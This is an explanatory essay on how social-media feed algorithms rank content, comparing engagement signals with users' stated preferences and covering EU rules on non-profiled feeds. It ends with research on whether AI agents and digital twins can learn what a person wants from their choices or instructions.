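Walter Quattrociocchi, a data scientist quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), thinks the algorithm promoted whatever drew engagement, which was more conservative at that time. Posts in the algorithmic feed had almost five times as many likes on average, which is consistent with his explanation. Promoting engaging posts might favour the left in another country or year. But likes alone can't establish the company's reasons, and reacting to a post doesn't necessarily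 mean wanting to see it.

The participants used X at least several times a month, and effects are probably smaller for occasional users. No one knows whether the shift would grow or fade over years. X's Following tab has also changed since 2023, when it was chronological. NDTV's *Elon Musk Launches 'Following' Feed On X* describes an update under which Grok, X's chatbot, ranks the tab by engagement and relevance by default, though users can still select chronological order.

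### Europe's right to a feed without profiling

Article 38 of the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires very large platforms to offer at least one version of each recommender that does not use profiling, meaning predictions from a user's personal data. Platforms usually comply by offering a chronological feed. Article 27(3) requires platforms that offer several versions to make the choice easy to reach.

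Facebook and Instagram let users switch off the profiled feed but returned them to it whenever they reopened the app or moved between its sections, as Fabbri explains in *Ineffective by design* (2026). The Dutch digital rights group Bits of Freedom sued, and in October 2025 the Amsterdam District Court ordered Meta to remember users' choice and make it easier to find. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal upheld the order in *Meta Ireland vs Bits of Freedom* (2026) and doubled the maximum penalty to €10 million. Meta made the changes in January 2026 but has appealed to the Dutch Supreme Court. The order covers only the Netherlands, and Bits of Freedom notes in *Where do we stand in our legal fight* (2026) that users in other European countries will have to wait.

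Enforcement elsewhere is patchy. By July 2026 the European Commission had issued no official guidance on how platforms should design the choice. EU DisinfoLab (2025) points out that Facebook's auditors had not objected to the resetting option. In *Beyond the Checkbox*, Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues (2026) examined the first audits of YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok and found inconsistent methods and little technical depth.

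It is also unclear how many people use the option. The Commission sought outside experts in August 2025 to help find out how often users switch, and Fabbri still treats demand for such controls as an open question. In Gauthier and colleagues' study, 24% of participants already used the chronological feed, but this figure is a poor guide because the participants were frequent American users of a platform that offered the feed as a tab on the home screen.

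If the explanation based on follows is right, even turning the algorithm off for good does less than it seems to. A Dutch user who turns off profiling after five years on Instagram still sees the accounts that the algorithm led them to follow. The choice of feed would matter most when someone first joins, but the profiled feed is normally the default then. Platforms could help existing users by listing the accounts they followed after a recommendation and offering to remove them, though the DSA's feed option does not require this. A feed without profiling may still be worth having for reasons such as privacy or spending less time on the app.

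Switching many people's feeds at once might also have effects that experiments on individuals miss. Pisani, Gravino and Prevedello (2026), in *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement*, simulated this with Italian Twitter data from 2018 to 2022. Their model first estimates which politicians' and news outlets' posts each user sees, then whether the user retweets them. In the simulation, giving everyone a chronological feed spread users' attention across more accounts and made audiences less segregated, but modestly reduced engagement. However, users in the model can't retweet an account they did not retweet the month before, so it can't represent people discovering new accounts through the algorithm, the process that may make early exposure last.

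The European Commission has begun to act on algorithmic feeds as well as on the alternative to them. On 6 November 2026 it preliminarily found that TikTok had breached the DSA because its "For You" feed can draw people into repeated videos about subjects such as sadness or body image, according to the Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach*. It is also investigating X's recommender, including the planned move to a system based on Grok, according to SCL's *European Commission investigates Grok and X recommender systems*. Changes to the default feed would reach people who never look for an off switch, and new users before they have decided whom to follow.

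## What people click and what they say they want

Critics of ranking feeds by predicted engagement often suggest ranking posts by what users say they want to see. This would change little if people asked for the same posts they already click on. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, tested this on Twitter (now X) in February 2023.

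### An audit of Twitter's ranking

The 806 participants, all in the United States, installed a browser extension that copied the first ten tweets from their algorithmic feed before they could see the tweets. The researchers also collected the ten newest tweets from the accounts each person followed. On average, two or three tweets appeared in both lists. Participants then reported, for each tweet in random order, how the author seemed to feel, how the tweet made them feel, and whether they wanted to see tweets like it on Twitter. For political tweets, they also answered questions such as whether the author was hostile to the other side. The survey took about half an hour and paid $10, according to Milli and colleagues' 2023 preprint, and people could take it up to four times.

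In an earlier version of the paper, 62% of the political tweets the algorithm chose expressed anger and 46% expressed hostility towards the other side, compared with 52% and 38% in the chronological list. Across all tweets, the algorithm's choices made readers angrier (by 0.27 standard deviations) but also a little happier (by 0.12). Readers also felt worse about their political opponents (by 0.17).

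Participants could answer "yes", "indifferent" or "no" when asked whether they wanted to see similar tweets. They rated the algorithm's political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower than the chronological ones, but across all tweets they rated the algorithm's choices 0.06 standard deviations higher. That overall gain is small for a system that made people spend more time on the site in Twitter's own tests.

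Milli and colleagues did not record what participants clicked, relying instead on Twitter's ranking of tweets by predicted engagement. Participants may have engaged on impulse with the political tweets they disliked, or the algorithm may have predicted badly and they would have scrolled past. About 77% of participants leaned left, so the results may not hold for Twitter users in general. The study also measured reactions to single tweets, and those reactions may fade. Gauthier and colleagues' seven-week experiment on X found no change in hostility between the parties.

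### Ranking the same tweets by stated preference

The researchers then built a third list for each person from the ten highest-rated tweets in the two original lists, breaking ties at random. These tweets were happier than the algorithm's choices, and less angry, sad, anxious, partisan and hostile.

Almost all of the fall in partisanship came from removing tweets by the other side. The feed showed less hostility towards the reader's own side, but about as much towards their opponents. In this respect, Twitter's algorithm was less of an echo chamber than the new ranking based on users' stated preferences. Opponents wrote 16% of the political tweets the algorithm showed, compared with 11% in the chronological list, and the new ranking removed many of them. The new ranking's effect on how readers felt about either side did not differ significantly from the algorithm's.

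A small change to the method avoided much of this problem. With only three possible ratings, many tweets tie. If someone says yes to 14 tweets and the list has room for ten, any ten of them satisfy the person's stated preferences equally well. When Milli and colleagues broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets, hostility fell greatly and people didn't see more from their own side. The tie-break reflects the researchers' values rather than the users', but it only chooses between tweets that a user rated equally.

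These results come from fewer than 20 tweets per person, about half of which Twitter had chosen for engagement, while a platform can choose from far more. People might welcome polite posts from political opponents, but the lists may have contained few such posts.

### How replies may teach X the wrong lesson

A later study, *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026), did record how people responded to posts. The researchers studied 715 American users of X in September and October 2024. They asked participants about 19 basic values from a standard psychological theory, such as tradition, security, caring for others and protecting nature. An AI model then identified the values expressed in the posts in each person's two feeds.

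*Why social media algorithms feed you posts you dislike*, an article by the researchers in Fast Company Middle East, reports that the accounts people followed on X generally reflected their values. The "For you" feed tended to give more space than posts from those accounts did to values the user did not share. X's algorithm was most likely to promote posts about tradition, following rules and keeping society safe, and most likely to demote posts about looking after people, being dependable or protecting nature. The mismatch was more than four times as large for Democrats as for Republicans.

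Epstein and colleagues suggest that replies are the cause. They recorded participants' activity for 24 hours and found that people mostly liked and reposted content that matched their values. The posts people replied to matched less well, and those Democrats replied to slightly conflicted with their values on average (Petrova, 2026, *Social media algorithms on X promote content that conflicts with your values*). Replies made up only 6.8% of interactions, but X gives them a lot of weight (Gault, 2026, *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds*). If a reply counted ten times as much as a like, 7 replies and 93 likes would earn 70 and 93 points, so replies would supply 43% of the signal the algorithm used, and users who argued with a post would be shown more posts like it.

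Stanford University's *How ‘For You’ feeds amplify outrage* goes further, stating that users are more likely to engage with content they disagree with. This claim is hard to reconcile with the data on likes and reposts. The finding is that one rare kind of engagement, which X weights heavily, often expresses disagreement.

The study was observational, so it can't confirm that replies caused the mismatch. Petrova notes that posts popular across X tended to fit Republican values better, so showing everyone the same popular posts would also produce a larger mismatch for Democrats. Some mismatch could also arise by chance. Suppose a nature lover follows accounts that devote 20% of their posts to nature, compared with 5% across X. If half of the "For you" feed came from strangers picked at random, nature's share would fall to 12.5%. The algorithm would seem to demote nature for the people who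 care about it most, even though it had learned nothing from their replies. A better test would be to reduce the weight of replies for a random group of users and measure whether the mismatch shrinks.

People's values also differ from what they want in a feed. Someone can care deeply about nature and open X to read about football. Milli and colleagues asked people whether they wanted to see similar tweets. The answers come closer to a stated preference, though people may have many reasons for giving them.

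### Two selves and one click record

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, model how people can keep using a product that they would rather use less. Each user has an impulsive self that reacts to whatever comes next and a reflective self that weighs the value of the session against other uses of the time. The platform sees what the user does but can't tell which self did it. The problem arises even though the model assumes that the platform wants to make users better off.

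A simplified version with invented numbers shows how more use can mean less welfare. A session begins with some posts that the reflective self is glad to read, each adding 1 to welfare after allowing for the time it takes. When these run out, the reflective self would stop, but the impulsive self may carry on. Each further post wastes time and subtracts 1 from welfare. If the chance of carrying on after each post is *p*, the average number of wasted posts is *p*/(1 − *p*).

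| Feed | Good posts | *p* | Posts viewed | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0.50 | 11 | 9 |
| B | 10 | 0.90 | 19 | 1 |
| C | 18 | 0.50 | 19 | 17 |
| D | 10 | 0.95 | 29 | −9 |

Use rises by 73% whether a company moves from feed A to feed B or to feed C, but welfare falls from 9 to 1 with B and nearly doubles with C. The company therefore can't tell from the number of posts viewed whether welfare rose or fell.

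Feed D would get the most use if people opened it, but users whose reflective selves expect to lose 9 by opening the app will stay away, so use will drop to zero. Kleinberg and colleagues show that engagement can rise steadily until users suddenly quit. A company that tracks only engagement would count each step towards D as a success.

One possible way to tell the selves apart is to look at when people come back, since the reflective self has more influence before a session than during it. Milli and colleagues cite a recommender design based on this idea. The design works less well if people open the app out of habit. The model also assumes that only the reflective self's welfare counts. But people can judge themselves too harshly, and an hour of silly videos after a hard day may do them more good than they admit.

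### Paying people to leave or use less

Economists have tested whether people are better off with less social media by paying them to give it up. For *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2020) asked 2,743 American Facebook users how much they would need to be paid to deactivate their accounts for the four weeks before the 2018 midterm elections. The researchers then randomly chose some of those who would accept less than $102 and paid them to deactivate.

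In one experiment, people who left Facebook gained about an hour a day, some of which they spent watching television alone or seeing friends and family. Their subjective well-being rose by 0.09 standard deviations. They also knew less about the news and became less polarised about political issues. Several weeks after the experiment, they were still using Facebook about a fifth less than the comparison group, and they asked for less money to stay off it again.

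The two measures of welfare conflict. The typical user asked for about $100 to give up Facebook for a month, which suggests a large benefit, yet people who gave it up reported feeling slightly better. Their asking price fell after they had tried going without it, perhaps because they had overestimated how much they would miss it. But the well-being gain is small, and the experiment left out the people who wanted the most money to leave.

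In *Digital Addiction* (2022), Allcott, Gentzkow and Song tested about 2,000 Android users for habit formation and self-control problems. They offered people in one group $50 for each hour they cut from their average daily use of Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers over three weeks. Use fell by 56 minutes a day. It was still 19 minutes lower in the three weeks after the payments stopped and 12 minutes lower in the three weeks after that, as expected if use is habit-forming.

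Another group got an app that let them set daily limits on their future use. Nobody paid them to use less, and they could have ignored the app, but over 12 weeks their use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%. People whose impulses matched their plans would have no reason to restrict themselves. The researchers fitted an economic model to these results and estimate that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use. Unlike the measured fall in use, that estimate depends on the model's assumptions.

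People may stay on a platform that makes them worse off because their peers are on it, not only because they lack self-control. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2023), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, asked more than 1,000 American university students to put a price on leaving TikTok or Instagram for four weeks. If other students stayed, users wanted an average of $59 to leave TikTok and $47 to leave Instagram. But they would have paid $28 for everyone at their university, including themselves, to leave TikTok, and $10 for everyone to leave Instagram. The answers had real stakes, which gave students a reason to be honest.

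Both TikTok prices can be true, as the example of a student with the average values shows. If a campus without TikTok is worth $0 to this student, a campus where everyone uses it is worth −$28, and being the only one to leave is worth −$87. Leaving alone is $59 worse than staying, so the student stays. Everyone else does the same, and each is $28 worse off than if they had all left. Much of the $59 reflects the harm of being left out, which exists because TikTok is popular, so an economist who saw only that figure would wrongly conclude that TikTok benefits its users.

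All three studies measure the effects of whole apps or platforms. Someone who deactivates Facebook loses the ranked feed, but also messages, groups, event invitations and advertisements. A student may dread missing out on TikTok regardless of how it orders its videos. The results show that heavy use is poor evidence of welfare, but they can't establish how much of the harm comes from ranking by engagement or how much of it a different ranking would remove.

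### Why stated preferences also mislead

People have nothing at stake when they answer a survey, so they can answer as they wish to appear. A participant who enjoys political insults may not want to admit it in a survey that has just asked whether the author is hostile. Milli and colleagues acknowledge this general concern, and they can't tell from their data how many of the "no" answers were sincere. The students in Bursztyn and colleagues' study had money at stake, which is harder to arrange for every post in a feed.

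Another difficulty is that people may judge a feed differently from the individual posts in it. A reader might want to see each of ten reports about a war, but not all ten in a row. Milli and colleagues' ranking adds up separate answers, so it would not account for this.

Survey answers are also scarce. If a user sees 200 posts a day and answers one survey question a month, the company has one stated preference for every 6,000 posts. To rank the other posts, it has to predict what the user would have answered, and it will probably rely heavily on clicks. If people who answer surveys differ from those who ignore them, the predictions will be worse for those who ignore them.

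Milli and colleagues describe a workshop at which 18 experts from seven large platforms agreed that many companies already predict users' survey answers and use those predictions to rank content. The experts also agreed that this can make users more likely to keep coming back. Stated preferences can therefore be useful alongside engagement, and a company may profit from giving them more weight.

### Changing the ranking for everyone

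Some researchers have tried to improve feeds without asking each user about each post. Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* describes an experiment that the university's William Brady and colleagues ran on Bluesky, a social network that lets outsiders build feeds. For eight weeks around the 2024 US election, 2,000 users each saw one of three randomly assigned feeds: one ranked by predicted engagement, one in chronological order, and a "diversified extremity" feed that gave less weight to extreme users. It demoted people who post very often, made toxic posts less likely to appear and made constructive ones more likely.

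Compared with the chronological feed, the engagement feed increased moral outrage and political content by about 37% before the election and nearly 80% after it. Its users came to see their network as more hostile to political opponents. The diversified feed contained less toxic and outraged content than the engagement feed, and after the election its users said they enjoyed Bluesky more. The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much of the benefit came from reducing the influence of extreme users.

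The engagement feed did not significantly change how much participants posted, liked or shared, so the experiment is a weak test of whether the diversified feed would reduce engagement on a company's platform. Bluesky's users also lean left, and the researchers built the engagement feed themselves to resemble those on X and Meta's platforms.

A larger experiment found that users do not always prefer a feed with social benefits. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) used a browser extension to test feed rankings with 9,386 people on Facebook, Reddit and X for up to six months around the same election. Participants kept the normal rankings or got one of five alternatives, which promoted constructive posts, added news from reliable sources or replaced political posts with ones likely to appeal across party lines.

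Taken together, the alternatives reduced hostility between the parties by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between how warmly people felt towards their own party and the other one shrank by 1.5 points on a 100-point scale, partly because they felt cooler towards their own. Active use fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit but rose by 0.32 on X, so X's usual ranking apparently did not maximize use. Well-being did not measurably change, and people reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms (by 0.038 standard deviations).

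The worse experiences came mainly from two of the five rankings, including the one that added news. The news ranking also produced the largest estimated fall in hostility, 0.044 standard deviations, but a company that ranked only by user satisfaction would reject it. Another ranking, which promoted constructive posts and demoted toxic ones, reduced hostility by almost as much without a statistically significant loss of satisfaction. All these effects are small, but the extension worked only on desktop computers, and most people use social media on their phones.

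### Telling the feed what to show

Another approach is to let people describe the feed they want, which takes far less effort than rating posts. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025), by members of the team that studied values on X, tests controls that set how strongly a feed reflects each of the 19 values. In experiments with 141 and 250 people, participants could use the controls to build feeds that reflected the values they wanted and differed substantially from the usual engagement-driven ones. Epstein warns in Stanford University's account that ranking by a person's own values could produce a feed that merely echoes those values, much as ranking by stated preference did on Twitter.

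In 2026, companies began to accept requests in ordinary language. Spotify's Taste Profile shows listeners a summary of their inferred tastes and lets them type what they want more or less of. It became available to adult Premium subscribers in the United States in September, after a test in New Zealand, according to Hypebot's *Spotify Now Lets Listeners Tell Its Algorithm What They Want* (2026). Listeners can ask for contemporary jazz even if they have never played any, while a system that learns only from listening would have no basis for recommending it. Changes usually appear within a few hours, and listeners can edit or delete their notes. The requests only guide the recommendations, so listeners can't set rules such as "always show" or "never show".

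Meta announced similar controls for Facebook on 13 October. Users can describe their interests and give feedback in their own words, and Meta says recommendations can change within the same session. Meta combines these instructions with the signals it already uses (Trattner, 2026, *You’ve Changed. Shouldn’t Your Algorithm?*). Neither company's description specifies how much weight a written request gets compared with a click.

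### When an instruction and later behaviour conflict

That weight matters when people click on something they have asked not to see. Suppose a system ranks videos by the predicted chance of a click and subtracts 0.3 for subjects the user wants less of. A disaster video with a predicted chance of 0.5 scores 0.2 and ranks below a cooking video at 0.35. Then the user watches a dozen news reports about an earthquake, and the predicted chance for disaster videos rises to 0.7. The next one scores 0.4 and ranks above the cooking video. The system still subtracts 0.3, but the user would reasonably think the instruction has stopped working.

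Trattner, who studies news recommenders, argues that they should not treat a user's deliberate correction as just another signal. People may watch a video because they enjoy it, because it frightens them or because they want to check whether it is true, and watch time can't reliably distinguish these reasons. If a user pauses a subject for a month, Trattner thinks the pause should last a month even if the user then reads an article about it. A platform could adjust its response to a softer "show less" request based on later behaviour, as long as it makes clear what the request means.

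The two-selves model supports following the instruction over the later click, since the click may come from the impulse the user was trying to control. The people who set limits on their own phone use apparently wanted this kind of protection. But some instructions express an ideal that the person has no real wish to live up to. If a user asks for documentaries and then skips every one for six months, there is good reason to doubt the request. Other instructions go out of date, as when someone who asked for no baby videos becomes a parent.

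Bernheim and Rangel's cautious rule can't settle such a conflict, so it may be better to compare the harm each mistake could do. If a platform keeps blocking a subject the user has come to like, the user can still search for it or cancel the instruction. If it brings back a subject the user wanted to avoid, such as gambling or dieting, the harm may be greater and the user may not know how to stop it. This is a reason to treat requests to remove a subject as firm and requests for more of something as open to revision. The platform could also ask the user when clicks and requests conflict, though frequent questions would be annoying.

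Most existing controls are weaker than this. TikTok says its topic controls do not remove subjects entirely, and after a reset on Instagram, recommendations start to adapt to the user's behaviour again. Trattner proposes testing such controls over time to see whether an excluded subject returns early and whether "show less" reduces how often a subject appears. Platforms have records of both users' instructions and what they saw afterwards, but outside researchers would need access to those records, or volunteers with browser extensions like the ones used on X.

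## Lottery choices and digital twins: whether an AI can learn what a person wants

An AI agent acting for someone has the same two kinds of evidence as a feed, what the person does and what they ask for. Behaviour can be ambiguous even when there is plenty of it. Suppose a service always lists film A above film B, and a viewer picks A 7 times in 10. The viewer may like A more, or may tend to pick whatever comes first. Another thousand evenings with the same list would not show which explanation is right, but swapping the films would. A viewer who likes A more would still pick it about 7 times in 10, while one who tends to pick whatever comes first would pick A only about 3 times in 10.

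If the viewer picks A 80% of the time when it comes first and 60% when it comes second, both taste and position affect the choice. Under the logit formula, a standard way to model such choices, the viewer would pick A about 71% of the time if position had no effect.

Even this estimate depends on a judgement that a film's position should not count. A viewer who trusts the service to put the better film first has a good reason to pick the top one. Repeatedly swapping the films cannot show whether following the order is a mistake.

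### Goals and errors

Computer scientists call the attempt to infer goals from behaviour inverse reinforcement learning. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that behaviour alone can never separate a person's goals from the person's errors. They describe a person by a reward function *R*, which scores outcomes by how much the person wants them, and a planner *p*, which turns those wants into behaviour and includes all the person's biases. An observer sees only the behaviour, π, where

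*p*(*R*) = π

For any reward function *R*, some planner produces exactly the observed behaviour, π. The proof is to choose a planner that produces π whatever the person wants. For example, at least three explanations perfectly fit a viewer who always picks film A.

| What the viewer wants | How the viewer chooses |
|---|---|
| Film A | Picks what they want |
| Film B | Always picks the opposite of what they want |
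| Neither more than the other | Picks A regardless |

An AI that accepted the second explanation would play film B for ever. More data wouldn't help, because the result holds even for an AI that can predict everything the person will do. Armstrong and Mindermann also apply an earlier theorem to show that, whatever the AI does, some goal that fits the person's behaviour would make its actions at least half as bad as the worst possible mistake.

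When several explanations fit equally well, scientists often choose the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, and find that choosing the simplest doesn't help either. Reversing both the goal and the planner adds almost nothing to the program, so "wants A and is good at getting it" is about as simple as "wants the opposite and is bad at getting it". They also argue, without a full proof, that the explanations people would find reasonable are longer than the absurd ones. A reasonable explanation has to describe human error in detail, including why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine.

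Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an AI needs some "normative assumptions" about what people are likely to want and what counts as a mistake, which it can't get from observation alone. People evidently share such assumptions, since they often agree when they judge each other's mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore hope that a few assumptions would let an AI infer the rest from data.

### Modest assumptions and better data

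*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) tried two such assumptions. The first was that people are fairly good at getting what they want, which rules out the viewer who always picks the wrong film. The second was that what people want in some tasks is already known, so the AI can learn their typical errors there and allow for them in other tasks. Both also assume that people plan the same way across similar tasks.

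One example is a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks and still misses the deadline. An AI with the wrong theory of human error might conclude that the student enjoys writing late at night, and delete the draft so that the student can write it again. An AI that accounted for people's tendency to underestimate how long work takes would infer that the student wanted to finish on time. In tests with simulated agents moving around a grid, learning the errors could work better than assuming the wrong ones. But the neural network that learned them modeled planning less accurately than an exact model would, and this reduced accuracy more than learning the errors improved it.

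Better data can also help. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that a small number of well-chosen environments can remove the ambiguity that comes from watching someone in too few situations. Swapping the two films is a simple example of changing the environment. Some ambiguity always remains, but it is harmless. For example, doubling every score in a reward function doesn't change which choice is best.

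That method relies on people choosing well, and it can fail when their errors are systematic. Someone may prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but a month later take $100 immediately rather than wait a day for $110. Economists call this hyperbolic discounting. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) proves that these people's behaviour generally doesn't contain enough information to identify what would be best for them. The two-selves model of social media use has a similar problem, because a platform can't tell which self clicked.

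Choices may also be too coarse to show what a person wants. In an example from *The Delegation Blind Spot* (Gupta, 2026), two customers' agents book the same hotel, one because it is quiet and the other because it is near a meeting. The platform can't tell from the bookings whether its customers would gain more from soundproofing or better transport. Gupta simulated such decisions with invented customers. The agents' choices alone did not settle which improvement was better in any of nine comparisons. The agents' reports of each customer's most important preference, used instead of the choices, settled three, and a simple program that read the preferences directly settled seven. Instructions can contain information that choices leave out, if people can put what they want into words.

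### Showing an agent or telling it

Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, compared people's risky choices with the instructions they wrote for an AI agent. They analysed data from 267 American adults, who each chose between 13 pairs of lotteries, such as a sure payment and a gamble on a larger one. The better lottery was easy to spot in two pairs and harder to spot in five, and the other six pairs tested for a well-known kind of inconsistency. Each person then wrote their instructions and could look back at their choices while doing so.

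Next, the participants chose one option from each of 13 new, similar pairs. Two agents, both running on the LLM Claude Opus 4.5, tried to predict these choices, one from only the person's first 13 choices and the other from only the person's written instructions. A participant's bonus could depend on a choice by either agent or on one of their own, which gave people a reason to choose carefully and write clearly. They didn't know that the researchers would use their new choices to score the agents, so they had no reason to make those choices match their instructions.

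| Information about the person | New choices predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| None | 65% |
| The person's written instructions | 71% |
| Instructions an AI wrote from the 13 choices | 73% |
| The 13 choices | 74% |
| The 13 choices, used by a standard economic formula | 75% |

An agent that knew nothing about the person scored 65%, because people often agree about which lottery is better. Using the person's choices raised the score to 74%, and using instructions raised it to 71%. The difference between 71% and 74% is statistically clear but amounts to only 0.4 of a question out of 13. The economic formula, which estimates how much each person dislikes risk, did as well as the LLM, so LLMs had no advantage in learning from this kind of data.

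Two choices were enough to match the instructions if they came from the harder pairs or from those that tested for inconsistency. Two choices from the easy pairs raised accuracy only to 68%. Nearly everyone chooses the same lottery in an easy pair, so the answer shows little about the individual.

Ellis and Huang think people struggled to put their preferences into words. The AI-written instructions show that text can work almost as well as choices, but they averaged 1,546 characters, compared with 239 for the human ones, and used terms such as "expected value" much more often. When the researchers repeated the analysis with GPT-5.4, however, the instructions it wrote were no more useful than people's own.

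The new lotteries in the experiment closely resembled the old ones, which gave past choices one advantage over instructions as a guide to what a person wants. A traveller can tell an agent that the next flight has to arrive before a wedding, which past flights won't show. But instructions can also be incomplete. Ellis and Huang describe a traveller who asks an agent for the cheapest flight from Melbourne to Washington and gets one with an extremely long layover, which the traveller had not thought to rule out.

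The choice-based agent did better for 46% of people, the instruction-based agent for 28%, and the two tied for the rest. Participants also chose which agent should act for them. Excluding ties, 56% picked the more accurate one, not significantly different from the 50% expected by chance. With about 195 people in this comparison, the true rate could be as high as about 63%, so participants may have been slightly better than chance at telling which agent was more accurate. Most picked the agent they expected to do at least as well as the other, but their expectations were often wrong. On average, those who chose the instruction-based agent believed it was more accurate, when it was actually less accurate.

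An agent that has both a user's instructions and their history must decide what to do when the two conflict. Claude followed the instructions in 67% of these cases and GPT-5.4 in 49%. A user who switches models could therefore get different decisions from the same instructions and history without knowing why.

### Allais-type choices

The six pairs that tested for inconsistency follow a pattern that the French economist Maurice Allais described in 1953. One set of probabilities in the experiment, with invented prizes of $30 and $40, gives these two decisions:

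| Decision | Safer lottery | Riskier lottery |
|---|---|---|
| First | A: $30 for certain | B: 80% chance of $40 |
| Second | C: 25% chance of $30 | D: 20% chance of $40 |

Many people choose A and D. Under expected utility theory, the standard economic account of choice under risk, this is inconsistent. If *u* is the value a person places on a prize, and winning nothing is worth zero, choosing A over B means that

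*u*(30) > 0.8 × *u*(40)

Multiplying both sides by 0.25 gives

0.25 × *u*(30) > 0.2 × *u*(40)

so the same person should choose C over D.

This pattern is hard to put into an instruction. "Play it safe" leads an agent to A and C, and "go for the highest average" leads it to B and D. To get A and D, the person would have to write something like "take a sure payment, but if I'll probably win nothing anyway, go for the bigger prize". An agent that had seen both choices could copy the pattern without anyone describing it.

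Ellis and Huang's results fit this explanation. They counted how many of four possible reversals each person showed in the first round. Among people with none, the two agents were about equally accurate. Each reversal lowered the instruction-based agent's accuracy by 4.1 percentage points and the choice-based agent's by 2.6. Some reversals were probably careless answers, since a person choosing at random would show two of the four on average. This would help explain why both agents predicted people with more reversals less accurately.

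Allais-type choices also make it hard, once again, to tell goals from errors. Someone who takes the sure $30 may reasonably want to avoid the regret of gambling it away, in which case an agent should choose A and D. If the person has simply misjudged the odds, the agent should correct one of the choices, but the choices don't show whether to replace A with B or D with C. Ellis and Huang score agents by how well they match people's choices, so an agent that copies a mistake gets the same credit as one that copies a real preference.

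### Twins built from 500 answers

Most decisions involve more than prizes and odds. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) compared 1,784 Americans with their digital twins in 19 preregistered studies. A digital twin is an LLM that receives a person's past answers and is asked to answer new questions as that person would. Each twin received its person's answers to more than 500 questions about demographics, personality, thinking skills and economic preferences, which took almost two and a half hours to collect. The people and their twins then answered the same new questions, which covered 164 outcomes, such as how willing they were to share an article or apply for a job.

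To measure accuracy, the researchers divided the average gap between a person's answer and the twin's by the length of the scale, then subtracted the result from one. If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, accuracy is 1 − 1/6, or about 0.83. For each outcome, they also calculated the correlation between people's answers and their twins' answers, which is high if people who gave higher answers tended to have twins that did too.

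| Information given to the LLM | Accuracy | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| More than 500 past answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Random answers, with no LLM | 0.629 | 0.001 |

Twins given the full set of answers as well as the demographic facts were not significantly more accurate than twins given the demographic facts alone. The correlation did improve, but only to 0.197, which is still low. It means the twins accounted for about 4% (0.197 squared) of the differences between people on a typical question.

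High accuracy and low correlation can occur together because people's answers are often fairly close to the average. An invented example with four people and a scale from 1 to 7 shows how.

| | Ana | Ben | Carla | Dev | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual answer | 2 | 3 | 5 | 6 | | |
| First method's prediction | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0.75 | 0 |
| Second method's prediction | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 0.75 | 0.99 |

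The first method gets the group's average exactly right but doesn't distinguish Ana from Dev, which might be good enough for a pollster. The second ranks all four correctly but overstates how keen each one is. A company deciding whom to send an offer might prefer it. But an agent spending Ana's money needs to know that her answer is 2, and both methods put it at 4.

Peng and colleagues' twins were closer to the first method. The twins' answers varied less than people's for 154 of the 164 outcomes. On average, they were also closer to the answers of an LLM that knew nothing about the person than to the person's own answers.

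### What the twins miss

Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, tested whether digital twins do better than simply predicting the average answer to each question for everyone. The average did better in all four datasets, by 1.1 to 2.9 points out of 100. In Peng and colleagues' data, the average scored 76.9 and the twins 75.8. The comparison is demanding because calculating the average requires other people's answers to the same question, which an agent facing a new decision may not have.

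The twins did contain some personal information. When Ahn and colleagues gave each twin's answers to a different person, the weak match between predictions and individual differences almost disappeared. To find out what was missing, they divided each answer into four parts:

answer = average answer + general tendency + specific response + noise

The general tendency is how high or low a person usually answers. The specific response is how the person differs from others on this question, as when someone likes jazz more than most people but cilantro less. Noise is whatever changes when the person answers the same question again.

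Ahn and colleagues used data from 2,058 people who answered some of the same questions twice, about four weeks apart, to estimate the sources of variation around the average answers. They attributed 6.4% of the variation to general tendencies, 54.8% to specific responses and 38.8% to noise. A perfect twin could therefore explain at most about 61% of the variation, but the actual twins explained about 5%. The twins recovered roughly a tenth of the specific responses, while people's own earlier answers to the same questions recovered 58%.

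The twins' performance depended heavily on the topic. On ten questions about support for policies, the specific responses they recovered accounted for 13.4% of the variation, compared with 0.4% on 29 other questions. Party and ideology are good predictors of someone's view of a policy, but a personality test may not help much in predicting how that person will react to a particular product.

The LLM may also have overlooked useful information. Ridge regression, a simple statistical method, used the same personal records and explained 9.0% of the variation in Peng and colleagues' data, about twice as much as the twins did. But the regression had the advantage of learning from other participants' answers to each question.

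### More favourable results

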